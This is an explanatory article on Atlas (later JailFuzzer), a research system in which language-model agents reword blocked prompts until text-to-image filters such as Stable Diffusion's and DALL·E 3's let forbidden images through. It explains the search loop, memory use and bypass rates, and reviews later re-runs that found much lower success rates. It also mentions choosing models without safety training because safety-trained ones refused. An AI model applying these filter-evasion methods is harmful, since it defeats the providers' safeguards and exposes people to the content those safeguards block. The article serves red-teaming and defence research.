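# Atlas (later JailFuzzer): language-model agents that search for gaps in image generators' safety filters

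## Image safety filters and the paper that tested them

Atlas is a research system in which language-model agents search for gaps in the safety filters of text-to-image models, which generate images from written descriptions called prompts. Yingkai Dong and three colleagues at Shandong University, together with Ning Yu of Netflix's Eyeline Studios, first posted the work in August 2024 and renamed the system JailFuzzer in the June 2025 version of their paper. When a filter blocks a prompt, the agents reword it and try again until the generator returns an image that still resembles the blocked request. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* reports success on about 80% of the requests tried against DALL·E 3, then a commercial image generator from OpenAI, and on 82% to 100% against the filters tested on the openly available Stable Diffusion models.

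### What a filter checks, and when

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image matching the embedding remains. A provider can put a safety filter before the diffusion model, put one after it, or use a filter that draws on information from both points. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) found no existing classification of these filters and created their own, which Dong and colleagues adopted.

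A text-based filter checks the prompt. The simplest kind uses a list of forbidden words. Others block any prompt whose embedding is too close to that of a forbidden phrase, or pass the prompt to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden. A text-based filter can refuse a request before the provider uses any computing power to generate an image, and it normally gives the same result for the same prompt.

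An image-based filter checks the image after it is generated. It is typically a classifier trained on labelled examples of acceptable and forbidden pictures. Because each generation starts from fresh noise, the same prompt can produce one image that passes the filter and another that does not. A text-image-based filter uses numerical representations of both the text and the image.

To illustrate safety filters without disturbing pictures, Yang and colleagues used a filter that forbids cats and dogs, and Dong and colleagues later did the same. If a provider forbids cats, a word list stops every prompt containing "cat" but lets through a description of a small whiskered pet that purrs, which the generator will probably draw as a cat. An image classifier could catch that drawing whatever the prompt's wording, provided the animal looks enough like the cats in the classifier's training data.

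### Stable Diffusion's built-in filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety filter but did not document how the filter worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the version 1.4 filter from the public code. The filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, so that a photograph of a cat and the words "a cat" have similar vectors.

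The generator first finishes the image. CLIP's image encoder converts it to a vector *v*, and the filter computes the cosine similarity between *v* and each of 17 stored vectors *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, one for each concept the developers considered unsafe:

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) = (*v* · *c*ᵢ) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*c*ᵢ‖)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold *t*ᵢ. If cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) exceeds *t*ᵢ for any of the 17, the user gets a black image. The code also contains three "special care" concepts. When an image comes close to any of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 and so blocks more readily.

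Yang and colleagues class this as a text-image-based filter because the stored vectors come from text. The label is a little misleading, since the filter doesn't use the user's prompt. It compares the finished image with a fixed list of vectors, so it treats a forbidden image the same way whether the user asked for it outright or got it by accident.

Stable Diffusion's developers published the 17 vectors but withheld the words behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a user of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, proposed documentation stating that the words were withheld to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers themselves told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues nevertheless recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly by running a large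 vocabulary of candidate words through CLIP and comparing the results with the stored vectors.

All 17 forbidden concepts refer to nudity or sexual content, and the three special care concepts refer to depictions of children. None covers violence or gore, so there was no filter to bypass for that material. The filter also blocks some harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 images for a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or "a man". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

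### DALL·E 3's safeguards

DALL·E 3, the commercial system that Dong and colleagues attacked, had considerably more safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes safeguards at nearly every stage, beginning with the training data, from which the company tried to remove the most explicit images. OpenAI loosened the broad filters on sexual and violent training images that it had used for DALL·E 2, because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and relied instead on narrower filters for the worst material.

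When someone requested an image, several text checks came first. Most people used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which could refuse to write a prompt for the image model. Classifiers scanned the conversation for violations of OpenAI's usage policy, and blocklists caught particular terms. ChatGPT also rewrote users' requests, partly to get better pictures and partly to remove details such as the names of public figures. This rewriting fits none of the three filter types because it changes the request instead of rejecting it.

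Image classifiers then checked the output. OpenAI built one for sexually suggestive images by joining CLIP's image encoder to a small scoring model. It first labelled the training images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, which produced bad labels because unsafe prompts often yield safe pictures. The classifier also struggled with images that had only one small offensive region, so OpenAI pasted offensive patches into harmless images, covering 20% of the area, and trained on the results. On a test set of 64 difficult images, many of them of this kind, the original classifier caught one. With better training data and a check of three crops per image, it caught 50. When the classifier flagged an image, the system could also generate a new one, using the classifier to steer the diffusion process away from suggestive content.

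OpenAI said it used so many layers because its testers found that early versions would draw forbidden content when given innocent words for things that look similar to it. Checking the prompt alone cannot fully fix this weakness. OpenAI also tested the layers on 500 real user prompts that seemed likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

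ChatGPT and the programming interface (API) did not always have the same protections, so a bypass rate for "DALL·E 3" applies only to the route and time tested. Nobody can now repeat the measurement through OpenAI's API. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and removed DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026. A dedicated DALL-E tool remained in ChatGPT after that, although newer models had already replaced the technology behind it. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gives the tool's retirement date as 30 August 2026, and Notebookcheck names the built-in ChatGPT Images feature as its successor.

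OpenAI has also been replacing DALL·E 3's successors quickly. It introduced image generation within its GPT-4o model in March 2025. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the new approach "significantly more capable" than DALL·E 3 and said that it drew on the existing safety infrastructure. The company recommended its GPT Image models, including gpt-image-2, to developers leaving DALL·E 3. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it would also retire gpt-image-2 in February 2027, and it now recommends two gpt-image-2.6 models to developers.

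### The attacker, and what counts as success

Dong and colleagues assume the attacker is a paying user who can only send prompts and see what comes back, which security researchers call black-box access. The attacker cannot inspect the model's weights, read the filter's code or learn how close a prompt came to passing. The attacker can also send only a limited number of queries, meaning prompts to the generator under test. Yang and colleagues, who make similar assumptions, give two reasons for keeping that number low: services charge by the query, and many attempts make detection more likely.

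Any harmless prompt gets past a safety filter, so Yang and colleagues define success relative to a particular blocked prompt. In their definition, *F*(*M*, *p*) is 1 if the filter *F* blocks prompt *p* on model *M*, and 0 if it lets the prompt through. Given a target prompt *p*ₜ with *F*(*M*, *p*ₜ) = 1, the attacker wants a new prompt *p*ₐ such that *F*(*M*, *p*ₐ) = 0 and the image *M*(*p*ₐ) has similar content to *M*(*p*ₜ). Dong and colleagues call a prompt that meets both conditions a jailbreak prompt. With the cat filter, for example, a prompt that passes but produces a rabbit is not a jailbreak prompt.

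Yang and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why such prompts exist. They treat any filter, even one that examines images, as a boundary in the space of text embeddings, with blocked prompts on one side and allowed prompts on the other. Prompts that mean roughly the same as the target prompt form a small ball around it. If the boundary cuts through the ball, some allowed prompts still carry the forbidden meaning, and a search can find them. A filter whose boundary followed meaning perfectly would leave nothing to find, and the argument gives no reason to think that every filter must fall short of this. It does explain why an attacker doesn't need to know the filter's internals, and needs only a way to propose nearby prompts and see whether the filter blocks them.

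### Three earlier attacks

People made the first attacks on image filters by hand. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier manual technique and found that it got past Stable Diffusion's filter 23.51% of the time but never got past DALL·E 2's. Their own method, SneakyPrompt, automated the search. It uses reinforcement learning to choose substitutes for the sensitive words in a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a reward. Here the reward depends on passing the filter and on keeping the image close to the original request. SneakyPrompt also needs a text encoder running on the attacker's own machine, either the same one the target uses or a stand-in.

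The substitutes tend to be meaningless strings or unrelated words, a weakness that Dong and colleagues single out. A person would notice them at once, and a program could detect them by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The problem is worse in Ring-A-Bell, the second attack in their comparison. It searches for words that reproduce the numerical representation of the whole prompt, but does little to ensure that those words form a sentence. Dong and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 860 for SneakyPrompt, 9,182 for Ring-A-Bell and 38 for Atlas on prompts aimed at Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter.

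The third attack, DACA, produces fluent prompts and scored 42 on the same measure. It uses a language model to rewrite the entire request, often at great length. But it always follows one rewriting pattern, and Dong and colleagues attribute its low success rate to this narrow range. Neither DACA nor Ring-A-Bell improves its prompts over repeated attempts, so extra queries would not help them. SneakyPrompt uses the target's responses to improve its prompts, but it produces gibberish. Atlas was an attempt to combine fluent text and feedback in one system.

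### Fuzzing, and three versions of the paper

For the feedback, Dong and colleagues turned to fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzing is routine in the software industry, and by 2025 one continuous service, OSS-Fuzz, had reported more than 50,000 bugs in open-source programs. The version they adapted has three parts. A seed pool holds the starting inputs, a mutation engine alters them, and an oracle decides whether each result counts as a failure. Inputs that prove useful can go back into the pool for later rounds.

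Ordinary fuzzers can flip a few characters at random because each trial costs almost nothing and a crash is easy to recognise. With an image generator, random edits to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, each trial costs money, and the oracle has to judge whether a picture still shows what the blocked prompt asked for. Existing fuzzers for chatbots avoid part of this difficulty by starting from jailbreak templates that people have already written. When Dong and colleagues removed the templates from one of these, LLM-Fuzzer, its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 96% to 52%. In Atlas, language-model agents serve as both the mutation engine and the oracle, and the seed pool begins with the blocked prompt itself.

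This description fits the latest version of the paper, and accounts of Atlas differ depending on which version they draw on. The August 2024 version had a mutation agent, a critic agent and a commander agent. By September 2024 there were two agents, one for mutation and one for selection. The June 2025 version has a new title, renames the system JailFuzzer and uses fuzzing terms, with a mutation agent that rewrites prompts and an oracle agent that judges them.

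The new title was in use before June. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* appears in the table of contents for the 2025 Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, held in San Francisco from 12 to 15 May (IEEE, 2025). The paper is in the session on language-model security and starts at page 373.

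## How the two agents search for a prompt

Atlas stops searching when a prompt meets both conditions for a jailbreak: the filter passes it, and the image still matches the blocked request. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models with LLM-Based Agents*, the first version of the Atlas paper, put a number on the second condition using CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches a text. Atlas accepts a new prompt *p*ₐ in place of the blocked prompt *p*ₜ when

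*F*(*M*, *p*ₐ) = 0 and cos(*T*(*p*ₜ), *I*(*M*(*p*ₐ))) ≥ 0.26

where *T* and *I* are CLIP's text and image encoders. The calculation compares the new image with the old words. Comparing two images would be more direct, but the attacker has no image of the original request, because the filter withheld it.

The threshold of 0.26 comes from Yang and colleagues. The measure can reach 1, but CLIP's values rarely get near that. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed the measure in *CLIPScore* for grading image captions. They found that the cosine similarity between images and captions generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplied it by 2.5 to spread the scores between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues appear to use the unmultiplied cosine, which would put 0.26 about two-thirds of the way up the usual range.

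A stricter similarity threshold makes the search harder. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter, Dong and colleagues found a jailbreak prompt for every target at thresholds up to 0.26, for 95.41% of targets at 0.28 and for 90.82% at 0.30. The mean number of queries rose from 4.05 at a threshold of 0.22 to 23.16 at 0.30. Many of the queries are therefore needed to preserve the target's meaning, since getting past the filter with a vaguer picture takes only a few.

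### One round of the search

In this design, an agent is a language model with a memory and a set of actions it can take, such as running another program. The mutation agent uses a vision-language model, so it can examine the generator's output. The oracle agent uses a text-only language model. A simple program with fixed rules carries messages between the agents and sends prompts to the generator. This program is called the "commander agent" in the paper's first version, although it contains no language model.

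A round starts when the generator responds to the current prompt. The mutation agent has to work out whether the filter blocked the prompt, which isn't always obvious to software because Stable Diffusion returns a black image when its filter is triggered. The agent first describes the image, then decides in a separate step whether the filter was triggered. Dong and colleagues took this order from earlier research on how vision-language models reason.

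If the filter blocked the prompt, the mutation agent looks at earlier prompts that succeeded, works out what helped them, plans a change and writes five candidate prompts. If the prompt passed, a separate tool computes the CLIPScore, which measures how closely the picture matches the original request. A score of at least 0.26 ends the search for that target. If the score is lower, the mutation agent plans a change meant to bring the picture closer to the request and again writes five candidates. The search uses CLIPScore because it allows a fixed minimum score, whereas the vision-language model judged resemblance inconsistently.

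The oracle agent then chooses among the five candidates. Because a block doesn't show how close a prompt came to passing, the oracle agent imitates the filter. It scores how likely each candidate is to pass, using examples of prompts that the real filter blocked and prompts that it let through. The controlling program sends only the top-scoring candidate to the generator, so the other four use no queries.

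Dong and colleagues write the score for a set of candidates *C* as

*S* = λ₁ · *S*₁(*C*) + λ₂ · *S*₂(*p*ₜ, *C*)

where *S*₁ rates the chance of passing the filter and *S*₂ rates closeness in meaning to the original request. This looks like a weighted average, but the researchers always set one weight to 1 and the other to 0. After a block, the oracle agent scores candidates only on their chance of passing. After a picture that strayed from the request, it scores them only on meaning. It never trades one aim against the other, so the candidate that best restores the meaning may run straight back into the filter, and the next round then has to deal with that.

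### Getting a police dog past the filter

For their harmless demonstration, Dong and colleagues used an image classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal, and blocked any picture it labelled a cat or a dog. One blocked request described a police officer with a well-trained dog that helped him catch criminals. Atlas's successful version mentioned the officer's "loyal companion" instead of a dog, and Stable Diffusion XL, the generator in this example, still drew a dog based on the context.

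If the generator had drawn the companion as a human partner instead of a dog, the picture would have passed the classifier but probably scored too low against the original request. The mutation agent would then have had to suggest the dog more strongly, perhaps by mentioning a leash, risking another block.

Because the classifier checks only the image, removing the forbidden word is not enough. The new wording must produce an image that the classifier mislabels but that CLIP still matches to the original text. In another of the paper's examples, the original prompt describes a cat that jumps onto a counter and bats at some bread. Atlas added a flicking tail and a bug on the floor but kept almost all of the sentence, including the word "cat", so a list of forbidden words would have blocked the new prompt.

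For this test, Dong and colleagues told the agents that the filter was meant to block pictures of cats and dogs. This departs slightly from their assumption that the attacker knows no details of the filter, though providers often publish the kinds of content they forbid.

### What the agents remember

The system improves during the search by storing results and showing some of them to the agents later. This technique is called in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without being retrained.

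Both agents use this record of past attempts. The mutation agent receives only successful prompts, by default the five closest in meaning to the current request. The oracle agent receives both successes and failures, ten by default, because it needs both to imitate the filter. A retrieval tool chooses the examples by converting the original request and the stored prompts into embeddings and ranking the stored prompts by their cosine similarity to the request. A request about a dog in a park would probably bring up earlier dog prompts before cat prompts.

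The memory is empty when Atlas starts on its first target, and it carries over from each target to the next. The mutation agent plans its changes without examples until the memory holds enough successes to learn from.

Dong and colleagues tested several memory settings against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter:

| Past prompts shown to the mutation agent | Past prompts shown to the oracle agent | One-time bypass rate | Mean queries |
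|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.65% | 12.11 |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 7.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 8.31 |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 7.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 50.46% | 9.85 |
| 20 | 20 | 52.29% | 9.64 |

The one-time bypass rate is the share of target prompts for which the search finds a jailbreak prompt. The percentages are consistent with a set of 109 targets, in which case Atlas without memory failed on 20 of them. With memory, Atlas had no failures and needed about 40% fewer queries on average.

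Giving the mutation agent too many past prompts worked worse than giving it none. With 20 prompts instead of 5, the bypass rate fell to about 50%. Dong and colleagues give two reasons. The examples could exceed the amount of text the model can take in, which forced Atlas to restart rounds that might otherwise have succeeded. Long inputs also led the model to make up details or miss part of its task. The number of examples mattered much less for the oracle agent, where doubling it from 10 to 20 made little difference.

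### Returning to the prompts that failed

Atlas works through a pool of target prompts in repeated passes. By default, it allows each target four queries in the first pass and ten in each later pass, up to a total of 60. If Atlas reaches the limit for a pass without success, it moves on to another target and tries again in the next pass. By then, its memory may contain new successes with similar requests.

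Atlas starts each new pass from the original request. If it continued from its last failed rewrite, it could keep making small changes to a prompt that none of them would fix. Starting again lets the mutation agent try a different direction, with more examples to draw on.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in filter, the hardest target took 47 queries, so it was solved in the sixth pass. Memory alone doesn't explain late successes like this one, because later passes also give each target more attempts. The version without memory had the same limit of 60 queries per target and still found a jailbreak prompt for about four targets in five.

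The exact schedule of query limits mattered little. Dong and colleagues tried one schedule that allowed four queries in the first pass and five in each later pass, and another that started at four and doubled with each pass. Atlas still found a jailbreak prompt for every target, averaging 8.20 queries with the first schedule and 7.76 with the second, compared with 7.04 with the default.

The reported average of 7.04 queries per target comes from a pool of related requests, where the first few searches help shorten the later ones. Someone with one request and an empty memory should expect results closer to those without memory, although the oracle agent could still learn from failed attempts at that request. An attacker who already has jailbreak prompts from another method can also add them to the memory before starting.

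### Whether two agents are better than one

Dong and colleagues compared three set-ups on Stable Diffusion to find out what each agent contributes. In the simplest, a vision-language model had to recognise a block, compare the picture with the request and write a new prompt all at once. The second used a mutation agent without an oracle agent. It worked in separate steps under the controlling program and produced one new prompt per round. The third was the full system. Later versions of the paper describe these set-ups as having zero, one and two agents, while the first version describes them as having one, two and three because it counts the controlling program as an agent.

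The vision-language model on its own had a much lower bypass rate than the other setups. Given a long list of tasks, it made mistakes and skipped some of them. Dividing the work into small steps mostly solved this, and one agent succeeded almost as often as two.

The oracle agent mainly reduced the number of queries. Without it, the mutation agent needed many more attempts to reach a similar bypass rate, since every rewrite had to be tested on the generator. The mutation agent therefore seems able to reach most of the same targets alone, given enough attempts. The oracle agent replaces paid queries, which the generator's operator can see, with extra computation on the attacker's own machine. This would matter less to someone testing a model they run themselves.

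### Why Atlas uses less restricted models

Dong and colleagues ran the mutation agent on LLaVA-1.5 or ShareGPT4V, two open vision-language models, and the oracle agent on Vicuna-1.5, an open language model. All three models have 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and none had strong safety training.

More capable models, including GPT-4 and its vision version, had safeguards that stopped them from processing the sensitive prompts in the main experiments. The researchers ruled out Llama 2 for the same reason. Vicuna-1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which suggests that the obstacle was the safety training rather than the underlying model's abilities.

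The choice of vision-language model, LLaVA or ShareGPT4V, made little difference. Dong and colleagues describe ShareGPT4V as generally the better attacker, but their figures hardly support a ranking. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter, both models reached a 100% bypass rate, with a mean of 7.04 queries for LLaVA and 6.98 for ShareGPT4V. Against DALL·E 3, LLaVA's bypass rate was slightly higher, at 81.93% to ShareGPT4V's 79.50%.

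Dong and colleagues expected stronger models to improve Atlas because they reason better and follow instructions more reliably. Such models might also cope better with long inputs, which had caused trouble for the vision-language model working alone and for the mutation agent when it was given 20 past prompts. Using a safety-trained model would first require getting around its refusals. The researchers cited earlier work that had removed such protections by fine-tuning or with examples in the input, but left the experiment for later.

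## What the bypass rates measure and how they held up

Dong and colleagues tested Atlas on two sets of prompts assembled by the SneakyPrompt team, one with 200 prompts for sensitive images and the other with 100 prompts about cats and dogs. They used both sets on Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3, but only the first 100 sensitive prompts on DALL·E 3, to save money.

The researchers could choose the filter for Stable Diffusion, and they attached one at a time: a list of forbidden words, a text classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT, an image classifier, another that works from CLIP's representation of the picture, and the harmless classifier that blocks cats and dogs. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in filter. DALL·E 3 came with whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place. It normally rewrites prompts, which the researchers tried to discourage so that the results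 would reflect Atlas's wording.

| Filter | One-time bypass rate | Re-use bypass rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.0–5.7 |
| Text classifier | 82–90% | 100% | 10.7–15.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter | 100% | 50–52% | 7.0 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 52–61% | 2.1–7.8 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 51–69% | 3.2–8.4 |
| Cat-and-dog classifier | 94–97% | 51–60% | 6.1–10.1 |
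| DALL·E 3 | 80–82% | 68–70% | 14.5–15.3 |

The ranges cover the different Stable Diffusion models and both of the vision-language models that ran the mutation agent.

### A share of which prompts?

Judging by the arithmetic, Dong and colleagues probably counted only the prompts that each filter blocked at the outset, which agrees with their definition of a target. Atlas's 81.93% bypass rate on DALL·E 3 with LLaVA equals 68 out of 83 prompts and can't be a share of 100. The matching re-use rate of 67.65% equals 46 out of 68. The text classifier's rates likewise fit a total of 188 prompts instead of 200. A 98% rate for a pool of 50 prompts fits this explanation less easily because it implies that all 50 counted, but the researchers may have picked blocked prompts for that test.

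If the inference is right, DALL·E 3 accepted 17 of the 100 sensitive prompts unchanged, and Atlas failed on 15 of the other 83. Each filter's bypass rate would also be a share of a different number of prompts. The text classifier blocked 188 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter only about 109, so an 88% bypass rate against the classifier would represent more jailbreak prompts than 100% against the built-in filter.

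The rates also depend on how long Atlas may keep trying. In one test in the June 2025 version of the paper, Atlas had succeeded on 33.07% of the targets after its first pass through them, 62.20% after the second, 96.85% after the third and 100% after the fifth. An operator who cut off users after a few blocked requests would therefore face a much lower success rate than the headline figure.

### Why re-use fails about half the time

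To measure re-use, Dong and colleagues resubmitted the successful prompts with a new random seed, the number that sets the noise an image starts from. The seed doesn't affect text filters, so every prompt that had passed one passed it again.

Reusing a prompt with a fresh seed produces a different picture, so a filter that examines the picture has a new one to check. Between about 30% and 50% of the prompts failed on this second try. Part of this drop comes from how Atlas searches. It stops at the first image that meets its conditions, so its successes include some prompts that usually fail but happened to produce one acceptable picture.

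This is only a small obstacle for an attacker who can resubmit a prompt. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. But the average could combine prompts that nearly always work with others that never work again.

The perfect re-use rate for text filters is also a little suspicious. A new seed changes how closely the image matches the request, and Atlas's images averaged only 0.27 to 0.28 on CLIPScore in the pass-by-pass test, just above the required 0.26. Some of the new images should therefore have fallen below that threshold and counted as failures. The researchers probably counted only whether the filter let the prompt through.

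On DALL·E 3, the two rates together imply that Atlas found a prompt that worked twice for 46 of the 83 blocked requests (55%).

### Comparison with earlier attacks

Dong and colleagues also ran SneakyPrompt, DACA and Ring-A-Bell against these filters. Atlas had the highest one-time rate against every filter, with its largest lead against the text classifier. Its re-use rate was similar to SneakyPrompt's and sometimes lower than DACA's, although DACA found fewer prompts to re-use. SneakyPrompt also had high bypass rates on Stable Diffusion but usually needed far more queries than Atlas. The difference in queries was smaller against the word list, where a bypass mostly requires replacing the sensitive word.

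LLM-Fuzzer, the chatbot fuzzer that starts from human-written templates, reached bypass rates of 58% and 51% in two tests where Atlas reached 100% and 88%. This supports building a fuzzer specifically for image generators, since templates written to manipulate a chatbot have no obvious use in describing a picture.

DACA had looked stronger in its original paper, *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023). Yimo Deng and Huangxun Chen reported a mean one-time bypass rate of 74.8% on DALL·E 3, with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts. The rate was 92% for crime and 44% for erotic content, so the average depends heavily on the mix of subjects. The sensitive prompts in the Atlas tests are sexual, DACA's weakest category, so the comparison may understate how well DACA works on other subjects.

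### A matching picture may not be a harmful one

Dong and colleagues relied on CLIP to judge whether a picture matched the request, and did not require a detector or a person to confirm that it contained the forbidden content.

Suppose the blocked prompt describes a cat on a sunny windowsill, watching a bird. A picture of the sunny windowsill and the bird, with only a vague bundle of fur in place of the cat, might score above 0.26 because it matches most of the description, even though a provider that forbids cats would not object to it. Sensitive requests have the same problem when the forbidden part is one detail in an otherwise ordinary scene. In *JANUS* (2026), a paper on another attack, Zheng, He and colleagues describe CLIP as coarse-grained for this purpose. On one of their own measures of success, the best attack in their comparison reached only 3.39% on DALL·E 3.

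As a second check, Dong and colleagues compared Atlas's images with 4,000 real sensitive images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two collections of images are. For reference, images that an unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the sensitive prompts had an FID of 133 from the real ones, and non-target images had an FID of 299.

Atlas's images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored between 132 and 158, which is good evidence that, as a group, they resembled the images the filter was supposed to block. The images from the two newer Stable Diffusion models scored roughly 190 to 233, between the two reference points.

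The DALL·E 3 images had FID scores of 309 with LLaVA and 305 with ShareGPT4V, slightly worse than the non-target reference. Dong and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E 3's distinctive style, which differs from that of the comparison images, and add that the earlier attacks scored even worse. That is plausible because FID responds to style as well as subject. Small samples also tend to raise FID, and there were probably fewer than 70 successful images. But if style can outweigh subject in the score, FID can't show that the DALL·E 3 images were harmful, which leaves CLIPScore as the only support for the 80% figure.

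### Numbers that disagree

Some of the paper's figures conflict. In their discussion of DALL·E 3, Dong and colleagues give an average of 13.38 queries, which is lower than both values in their results table (15.26 for LLaVA and 14.49 for ShareGPT4V). For the cat-and-dog filter, the discussion gives a bypass rate of 90%, but the table gives 94% to 97%. The averages for the other filters do follow from the table, so the conflicting figures may come from an earlier set of results.

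The re-use rate for ShareGPT4V against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter changed more, from 100% in the September 2024 version to 51.64% in the June 2025 version. The earlier figure would have been very odd for a filter that examines the image, and LLaVA's rate in the same test was about 50%. The correction makes the results more coherent, but anyone citing the earlier version would report a re-use rate almost twice as high.

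### A re-run with a nudity detector

In July 2026, a group unconnected to the Atlas team published much lower bypass rates for Atlas. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack with six existing ones, including Atlas under its later name, JailFuzzer. The lead author, Dongdong Yang of the 360 AI Security Lab in Beijing, is not the Yang behind SneakyPrompt.

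The test used 95 prompts with a high risk of producing nudity from I2P, a public collection of prompts by real users. An attack counted as a success if NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, flagged the resulting image. With filters attached to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Atlas succeeded on 64% of prompts against a word list, 28% against a text classifier, 38% and 40% against two image classifiers, and 13% against the built-in filter. Its success rate was 5% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 6% on ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and 9% on Alibaba's Wan 2.5. It was also 5% to 9% against four defenses that alter the generator or its image-making process.

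The bypass rate fell most for the built-in filter, from 100% in the original tests to 13% in the re-run. The re-run used different prompts and a slightly later model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, but neither change seems enough to explain such a large drop. The definition of success probably matters more. If Atlas kept its usual stopping rule in the re-run, it would have accepted pictures that resembled the request but contained no nudity, and NudeNet would have counted those as failures.

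On Stable Diffusion XL, Atlas succeeded on only 19% of prompts, while another attack reached 63%. The model could evidently produce the images, so here too Atlas's rewriting may often have removed the explicit part of the request along with the wording that triggered filters.

NudeNet can also miss sexual images, because it detects particular exposed body parts and an image can be sexual without showing them. The 13% and the 100% therefore measure different things, and neither is simply a corrected version of the other.

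Dongdong Yang and colleagues tested requiring a success to satisfy both NudeNet and the 0.26 threshold, but they reported results only for their own method, whose rates fell by 2 to 14 percentage points. Running the same check on Atlas, or running NudeNet on the images from the original experiments, would have been more informative here.

Their interest in a rival method is another reason for caution, because researchers who propose a new attack have a strong incentive to tune it carefully and much less reason to get the best out of older ones. They state that all the attacks received the same output signals and comparable query limits, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The concern applies equally to Dong and colleagues' comparison, in which Atlas was the new attack.

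The ranking of the attacks held up better than the rates. Across all 16 settings in the nudity tests, Atlas averaged 21%, barely ahead of Ring-A-Bell at 20% and further ahead of SneakyPrompt at 13% and DACA at 8%. When the researchers switched to 100 prompts about weapons and conflict, however, Atlas fell behind SneakyPrompt, averaging 33% compared with 56%.

### A second re-run, using the original prompts

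In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (September 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues also compared Atlas with their own attack. Their results are especially useful because one of their three prompt sets consists of the same 200 sensitive prompts that Dong and colleagues used. To succeed on those prompts, an attack had to pass every active filter and produce an image that NudeNet flagged.

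On DALL·E 3, Atlas succeeded on 12% of the original prompts. It reached 16% and 17% on the two other prompt sets, as measured with Q16, a classifier that detects a wider range of inappropriate images. The fall from about 80% on the same original prompts could be due to the different test of success or to changes that OpenAI made to DALL·E 3 between the experiments. Wen and colleagues also reported that Atlas needed up to 29.55 queries on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with at most 15.45 in the original tests.

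| Tests | Success requires | Built-in filter | Word list | Text classifier | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Passing the filter and a CLIPScore of 0.26 | 100% | 100% | 82–90% | 80–82% |
| Dongdong Yang and colleagues | An image that NudeNet flags | 13% | 64% | 28% | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, original prompts | Passing all filters and an image that NudeNet flags | 13% | 19% | 56% | 12% |

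The last row is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues left Stable Diffusion's built-in filter on throughout and added the other filters to it, whereas Dong and colleagues tested filters separately. Atlas's rate rose from 13% against what appears to be the built-in filter alone to 56% with a text classifier added, even though an extra filter should make an attack harder. The 13% may instead refer to an additional filter of the same type, which would explain the discrepancy, but the description is unclear. Wen and colleagues also report one of their own results as 66.35% in the text and 76.35% in the table. Their exact figures deserve less weight than the low DALL·E 3 results, which are similar across all three prompt sets.

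### Higher rates when CLIP is the judge

A third group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), got results much closer to the original ones. *OrchJail* tested Atlas on three image-making agents, systems that use a language model to plan a picture and call several tools to draw and edit it. They ran Atlas with LLaVA, one of the models from the original experiments, on 100 prompts about violence, crime, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. Atlas succeeded on 63% of prompts with the agent GenArtist, 56% with CREA and 82% with LayerCraft, taking 9 to 15 queries on average.

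These researchers were also promoting a rival attack, so a competing interest alone can't explain the low rates in the other two re-runs. Unlike those re-runs, this test judged success with CLIP rather than a detector of harmful images. It also used different targets, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The CLIP test may even have been easier to pass than the original. Chen and colleagues describe the goal as an image that matches the harmful request, but their formula compares the image with the prompt that produced it. A rewritten prompt could therefore lose the harmful content and still count as a success if the image matched it. One jailbreak prompt they attribute to Atlas keeps the setting and people from a request for a violent scene but contains no violence.

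## Defenses tested against Atlas and its successors

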